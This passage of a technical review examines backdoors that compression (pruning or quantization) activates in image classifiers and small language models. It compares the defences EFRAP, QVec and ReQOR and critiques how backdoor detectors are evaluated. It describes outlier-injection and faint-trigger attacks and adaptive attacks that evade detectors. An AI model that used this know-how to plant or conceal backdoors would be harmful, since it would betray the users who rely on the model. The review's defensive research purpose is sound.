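| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10, Egashira | 92.87 / 97.34 | 88.83 / 5.42 | 87.53 / 9.30 |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10, Qu-ANTI-zation | 67.92 / 97.88 | 85.09 / 1.47 | 79.60 / 11.07 |
| MobileNet-V2, Tiny-ImageNet, Egashira | 32.58 / 98.15 | 19.52 / 38.62 | 30.98 / 12.86 |
| MobileNet-V2, Tiny-ImageNet, Qu-ANTI-zation | 18.60 / 90.24 | 29.62 / 2.39 | 35.98 / 1.49 |

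Each method had the lower ASR in three of the six settings. At 8 bits, both kept ASR below 7% on the same networks. EFRAP failed on one MobileNet-V2, where it left an ASR of 38.62% and lowered accuracy by 13 points. Few customers would deploy that network, however, because it classified only a third of images correctly.

The published procedure is inconsistent about how to choose α. The abstract claims that QVec needs no triggered samples, but the algorithm picks the α with the lowest ASR, which requires them. The results don't quite fit that rule either. For MobileNet-V2 on Tiny-ImageNet, QVec left 12.86% ASR against the Egashira attack with the 95% accuracy limit but only 1.69% with a 98% limit. Every α that meets the 98% limit also meets the 95% limit, so picking the lowest ASR should have left at most 1.69% with the 95% limit too. These inconsistencies make it hard to know how well QVec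 would work for a defender who has only clean data.

### Restoring full-precision behaviour in language models

Yang and colleagues also tested QVec on language models. After 8-bit quantization, 92.9% of the attacked Gemma-2B model's answers contained the attacker's keyword, and QVec reduced this to 0.07%. Seo and colleagues then ran QVec on other small models with α fixed at 0.3, since a real defender could not measure the attack's success. QVec still suppressed the three attacks described in the previous section, but scores on the multiple-choice general knowledge test MMLU fell by about 5 to 11 points.

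Their own defence, ReQOR, leaves the quantized weights alone and adds a correction to the output of each linear layer. It works as follows:

1. Run the quantized model on 50 ordinary prompts and record the inputs that reach each layer.
2. Feed each recorded input to both the full-precision and the quantized version of that layer, and take the difference between the two outputs.
3. Find the directions in which these differences are largest, using singular value decomposition.
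4. Restore the full-precision output along those directions.

Giving both versions the same input separates the error that a layer introduces from errors that earlier layers passed on. If P is the matrix that keeps only the chosen directions, the corrected output for an input z is

f(z) = f_Q(z) + (f_F(z) − f_Q(z)) P

where f_F is the full-precision layer and f_Q the quantized one. Suppose a layer has two outputs, which are 10 and 5 at full precision and 7 and 4.9 after quantization. The difference is 3 and 0.1. If the chosen direction is the first output, the corrected values are 10 and 4.9.

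The correction can be stored as two thin matrices, so the device does not need the full-precision model. Correcting 32 directions per layer increased average memory use from 2.81 to 2.90 GiB. Restoring every direction found in the differences used 4.90 GiB, compared with 9.74 GiB for the full-precision models.

Across four models and three attacks, the full correction reduced average attack success below 4% in most settings. The highest rate was 11.34%, for unwarranted refusals in the smallest Qwen model. MMLU scores were 0.9 to 3.2 points higher than without a defence. In three test settings, restoring the 32 main directions reduced attack success to zero, while restoring 32 random directions left it at 64%, 12% and 85%.

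Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 was almost as effective as ReQOR against these attacks but resulted in lower MMLU scores. ReQOR's clearest advantage was against an outlier-injection attack, in which a few very large weights stretch the quantization grid so much that many ordinary weights round to zero. Quantization raised this attack's success rate from zero to 68.17%. The rate was 65.58% with QVec, 58.67% with noise, 6.92% with ReQOR using 32 directions, and 0.33% with ReQOR's full correction.

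QVec failed because it did not move the weights far enough to change how they rounded. With an α of 0.3, for example, it moves a weight of 0.1 steps only to 0.13, and both values round to 0. QVec's own study had tested an attack that stretched the grid with outliers. The defence held up well, but on image classifiers that attack also seriously damaged clean accuracy. The version that Seo and colleagues used left the models working normally.

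ReQOR might do much worse against backdoors with a trigger. In the attacks it was designed for, quantization alone changes the model's behaviour, so ordinary prompts can reveal the affected directions. In the example with three weights of 0.16, the neuron's inputs are all 0 without the trigger, so the full-precision and quantized outputs are identical on clean data and ReQOR would have nothing to restore. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attacks designed to have little effect on ordinary activations. EFRAP is less vulnerable because it encourages flips whether or not the clean images activate the weights.

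### When the full-precision network has a backdoor

EFRAP and ReQOR both use the full-precision network as the reference for correct behaviour, so matching its outputs more closely could preserve any ordinary backdoor it already has. QVec moves the quantized network away from the rounding that the attacker expected, but an ordinary backdoor does not depend on rounding. Yang and colleagues explicitly exclude ordinary backdoors, and Li and colleagues also leave them to other defences.

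A customer who downloads a network therefore still has to check the full-precision version for active backdoors before using any of these methods. None of them deals with pruning-activated backdoors either. QVec also does not cover attackers who control the quantization software, because they can choose the final rounding and undo the correction.

### Comparing with a clean original

RIBAC's attacker starts from a clean network and never changes the original, so the full-size version is a trustworthy reference. A customer who still has it could compress it again with standard tools, and the new compact network would not contain the backdoor. This avoids the backdoor without detecting it, but it also removes the reason for hiring a compression service. Quantizing a network takes minutes, while pruning away 97% of the weights and recovering the accuracy may need the training data and far more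 computation.

Comparing the delivered network's weights with the original's is unlikely to show whether the compression service added a backdoor. Honest retraining after pruning also changes the remaining weights, while one version of the RIBAC attack left them unchanged. With quantization, a customer can check whether each delivered weight is the nearest rounding of the original, but honest services may also choose other roundings to improve accuracy.

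A better use of the original would be to search for a pattern that affects only the compact network. For each class t, the customer could look for a faint pattern τ that minimises

L(compact network, x + τ, t) + L(original network, x + τ, y)

where y is the image's true class. The first term is low when the pattern pushes the compact network's prediction to t, and the second is low when the original still classifies the image correctly. This would rule out adversarial perturbations that fool both networks. It would not rule out those that fool only the compact one, which are likely to exist because such perturbations transfer imperfectly between the two.

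To allow for them, the customer could prune the original to the same size and repeat the search on that network. If a pattern of the same strength succeeded on 99% of images with the delivered network but only 20% with the customer's version, the delivered network would be highly suspicious. This test uses as a detector essentially the control that was missing from the RIBAC experiments. The customer would again have to prune the network, but the result would only need to be similar enough for a fair comparison, not good enough to deploy.

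For quantization-activated backdoors, the customer already has a suitable reference in the full-precision network. That network classifies triggered images correctly, so the true trigger should satisfy both terms of the search. An estimated gradient would let the search backpropagate through the rounding.

The closest evidence comes from Seo and colleagues, who found that quantization changed internal activations more in backdoored language models than in clean versions. In the three settings they examined layer by layer, the changes were also concentrated in fewer directions. However, they used the clean models only to understand the attacks and report no detection or false positive rates. They also studied quantization, whereas RIBAC uses pruning. Phan and colleagues did not test comparison with the original as a defence, and the studies of EFRAP, QVec and ReQOR do not test RIBAC, so how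 well the comparison would work remains unknown.

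## How much the evaluations can show

Phan and colleagues write that RIBAC "can pass the tests" of several leading defences. A defence may find nothing because the backdoor is well hidden, or because the defence is incomplete, faulty or unsuited to compressed networks. To support the claim, a study has to show that the backdoor works in the tested network and that the same defence catches an easier backdoor in a similar network. It also needs clean networks for comparison, and enough networks of each kind to rule out luck.

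Few studies of compressed networks meet all these conditions, and the same is true of research on backdoor defences in general.

### A review of 183 defence papers

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) examined how researchers test backdoor defences. They collected the papers on these defences from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. They added STRIP and fine-pruning, which appeared elsewhere but often serve as comparisons. For each of the 183 papers, they recorded the datasets, networks, attacks and measures, and what the defender was assumed to know.

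More than 73% of the defences were tested on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a much larger collection of photographs. Most tests used visible triggers, and the newest of the five most popular attacks dates from 2021. About 65% of the papers from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences reported attack success rate (ASR), but only 48% and 39% reported clean accuracy. A defence that ruins the network can look perfect if clean accuracy is not reported. Most papers did not discuss how the defence affects a network without a backdoor, and only about 5% gave running times.

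Abad and colleagues then ran 15 or 16 defences themselves (the paper gives both numbers) against five attacks, on four architectures and three datasets. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time. Results depended heavily on the dataset. The repair method NAD was among the best on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet-1K it left networks with an average clean accuracy of 0.1%. Only MetaSift worked well on ImageNet-1K. It selects clean examples from the poisoned training data, and a customer who receives a finished network usually does not have that data.

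The i-BAU results are a warning against assuming it will work well on compact models. On CIFAR-100 networks without a backdoor, clean accuracy averaged 39.6% after i-BAU, compared with about 80% for undefended networks. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they acknowledge probably made several defences look worse than they are. But a defender who knew only that i-BAU did well on CIFAR-10 could easily use the default settings too.

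Repeating the same experiment also changed the results. In ten runs of one attack on a ResNet-18, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences, so a single run can be misleading.

The study also tested whether Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and a newer method called BAN could detect ten poisoned models. Two of the attacks failed on handwritten digits, with attack success rates below 6%, so a detector that didn't flag those models was not wrong. The description mentions only poisoned models, so the test gives no false positive rate, although the paper recommends testing defences on clean models. The study did not include pruned or quantized networks.

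### How many networks are enough?

Suppose a detector catches a share p of all networks with a certain kind of backdoor. If a researcher trains n such networks independently, the chance that the detector misses all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the detection rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For two networks, this is 1 − √0.05, or about 78%, so a detector that catches 78% of such networks would miss both in about one test out of 20.

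| Networks tested, all missed | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 18 | 25 | 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on detection rate | 95% | 78% | 45% | 26% | 15% | 11% | 5% |

Pandey and Ye ran five defences on the same two INT8 networks, and the defences detected no backdoors in these ten tests. Only two of the tests used Neural Cleanse, so the upper bound on its detection rate is 78%, not the 26% that zero out of ten would give. This is compatible with the TensorFlow Lite study, where Neural Cleanse flagged four of nine INT8 networks (95% confidence interval 14% to 79%).

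Knowing the cause of a failure can make up for a small sample. If a missing gradient explains the INT8 results, Neural Cleanse will miss the backdoor in every network that runs on the same software in the same way. Two networks are then enough to reveal the fault, but they provide very little evidence of how well Neural Cleanse works on INT8 networks once the fault is fixed.

Tian and colleagues used five backdoored and ten clean networks per setting. With a threshold that flagged at most one of the ten clean networks, Neural Cleanse missed all five full-size backdoored networks in 9 of the 36 settings. In each of those nine, the true detection rate could still be as high as 45%. The false positive rate is also uncertain, and could be as high as 39% when a threshold flags one of the ten clean networks. The general finding that detection rates are low is much firmer than the result for any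 single setting, since the averages for both pruning and quantization attacks were between 17% and 35%.

Phan and colleagues used four datasets. If Neural Cleanse was tested on one RIBAC network per dataset and missed all four, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its detection rate would be 53%, even if we generously assume that results from different datasets can be pooled.

Testing more images on one network does not show how much a defence's performance varies between networks. With 2,000 triggered images, a researcher can measure STRIP's miss rate on one network precisely, but the rate may be different on another. The results of Tian and colleagues' quantization attack on ResNet-18 varied so much between training runs that one network could not have represented the rest.

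Some recent studies of uncompressed networks use larger samples. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) uses 288 models. Each combination of dataset and architecture has 18 clean models, plus 18 backdoored ones for each attack type. The clean models differ in random seed, learning rate and batch size, so they cover some of the variation a defender would meet. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) tests its detector on 25 poisoned and 25 clean models, separate from the 180 used to train it.

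### Why the clean networks must be compressed too

Tian and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse, at its usual threshold of 2, flagged 6 of 10 clean, uncompressed MobileNets trained on GTSRB. If it flagged a backdoored MobileNet at the same threshold, that would therefore be weak evidence that it had detected the backdoor.

The number of classes may explain many of the false alarms. If a clean network's trigger norms were independent and normally distributed, each class would have about a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the median. The chance that at least one class falls that low would be 1 − 0.977⁴³, or about 63%, for the 43 classes of GTSRB, and about 21% for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Real norms are neither independent nor normally distributed, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that a defender should not use the same threshold for every task.

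A defender could use clean networks from the same task to set the threshold. On these MobileNets, a threshold that flagged at most one clean network in ten still caught 70% of ordinary backdoors. But compression may change the scores of clean networks, so a defender inspecting a compact model needs clean compact models to set the threshold.

An experiment by Tian and colleagues shows how much the wrong controls can distort a result. They checked whether training for compression had lowered MNTD's scores by training clean networks with the same objective but without the trigger, then comparing their scores with those of ordinary clean networks. In the table, an AUC near 0 means that MNTD scored the networks trained for compression as less suspicious than the ordinary ones.

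| Dataset and network | Known pruning rate | Range of pruning rates | Quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet-V2 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| GTSRB, MobileNet-V2 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

On GTSRB, training for compression lowered the scores even of networks with no backdoor. Neural Cleanse showed a similar effect. The low AUC for backdoored GTSRB networks therefore reflects both the backdoor and the training for compression. Comparing these networks with clean ones trained for compression would separate the two effects.

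The wrong controls can also make a detector look too good. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, MNTD had an AUC between 0.68 and 0.88 against the standard attack, but it also had an AUC between 0.72 and 0.81 for clean networks trained for compression. It may have been responding to that training and hardly at all to the backdoor.

The same doubt applies to MNTD's results after compression, where its AUC reached 1.00 in several settings. Tian and colleagues do not state whether the clean networks in that comparison were also compressed. If they were not, MNTD's high scores may partly reflect differences between compressed and uncompressed networks. Neural Cleanse's results after pruning are more convincing because it usually identified the attacker's target class, which pruning alone would not explain.

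### Adaptive attackers and adaptive defenders

An attacker can read about a published defence and design a backdoor to evade it. Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of the defence papers consider such an adaptive attacker, with a higher share at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). (Their introduction says that researchers almost never run such tests, which does not match this count.)

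RIBAC is not adaptive in this sense, because its objective has no term for evading STRIP, Neural Cleanse or any other detector. Its reported success against them appears to be a side effect of the faint trigger. An attacker who designed the backdoor to evade a particular detector might do so more reliably.

A good adaptive test also checks whether the backdoor still works. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that measures how strongly parts of the input influence the model's first prediction. In the strongest adaptive attack, the attacker trained the model to reduce this influence. The training removed both that influence and the backdoor. If the study had reported only the detection rate, the attack might have looked successful.

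That study reports detection at a 5% false positive rate. *TED-LaST* (2025), a defence against adaptive attacks, sets its threshold to give the same rate. Fixing the false positive rate prevents an attack from appearing strong just because the defender chose a poor threshold.

Defenders should be able to adapt as well. A defender who knows that a network is pruned or quantized can set a new threshold using clean networks compressed in the same way, train a meta-classifier on compressed examples, or use an estimated gradient. None of these changes requires access to the trigger, unlike choosing the setting with the lowest ASR.

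Pandey and Ye kept the settings from the original papers because they consider extensive tuning impractical for companies. That is a fair reason not to try dozens of settings, but restoring a missing gradient is a repair, not tuning, and setting a threshold on clean networks is an ordinary part of using a detector. Abad and colleagues recommend that studies that tune their own defence put the same effort into tuning the defences they compare it with.

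Attackers can vary their methods without targeting any particular defence. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues varied how the backdoor was planted, because high accuracy on standard benchmarks may not carry over to backdoors planted differently. A similar evaluation for compact models would test networks produced with several pruning methods and training lengths.

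### Designing a sound test

A test of Neural Cleanse on RIBAC could use six groups of networks:

| Backdoor | Full-size networks | Pruned networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | False positive rate before pruning | False positive rate after pruning |
| Visible patch | Whether the detector works at all | Whether it still works after pruning |
| Faint trigger | Whether faintness alone defeats it | The RIBAC attack |

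If Neural Cleanse found the patch but missed the faint trigger in both full-size and pruned networks, the trigger would be the likely cause of the misses. If it found both triggers in full-size networks but neither in pruned ones, the cause would be pruning. The clean pruned networks would also provide the control that the RIBAC experiments lacked.

If a detector missed all 59 networks in a group, the upper bound on its detection rate for that group would be 5%. With 25 networks, the bound would be 11%, which may be enough to decide whether the detector is useful. Training 59 networks per group is feasible for small images. Six groups would need 354 networks, and Tian and colleagues trained 4,096 example networks for MNTD for each combination of architecture and dataset. Larger images are harder, since several of Abad and colleagues' runs on ImageNet-1K exceeded time limits of 10 or 24 hours.

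When the backdoor exists before compression, researchers can use fewer networks by testing each one before and after compression and counting how many times the detector's answer changes. If compression had no systematic effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely. In Pandey and Ye's INT8 test, the answer changed for two networks, both from detected to missed, which would happen by chance one time in four. With five changes, the probability that all would be from detected to missed is about 3%.

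The test should cover several compression settings and report, for each one, the number of bits, which layers were compressed, how activations were handled, what share and kind of weights were removed, and any retraining. Researchers should also check how many weights the software changed, because a network labelled "INT8" can still be almost entirely in floating point.

Researchers need to measure clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) again after compression, and exclude networks in which the backdoor no longer works. The object-detection study accepts a backdoored model only if it meets set limits on both measures. Researchers should also report how many networks they excluded, because an attack that often fails after compression is less of a threat than it appears from the remaining networks.

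An evaluation has to run each defence in full. Fine-pruning includes retraining, which Phan and colleagues do not mention in their test of RIBAC. STRIP has to be run on triggered images as well as clean ones, and the results for trigger reconstruction should include the success rate of each reconstructed trigger. Publishing the code lets others check these details, and about 80% of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed do so. *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoors in federated learning, found that errors in the official code of several attacks had inflated their reported performance.

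For detectors, researchers should set the threshold on one group of clean compressed networks and measure the false positive rate on another. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* splits inputs in this way, using 50 clean prompts to set the threshold and 50 others to test it. Researchers should also report the detection rate with its confidence interval and the AUC, so that readers can distinguish a poor threshold from a detector that cannot separate clean networks from backdoored ones. For repair methods, they should report ASR and clean accuracy over repeated runs. They should also report the accuracy of clean compact models after the same repair, because compact models have little spare capacity.
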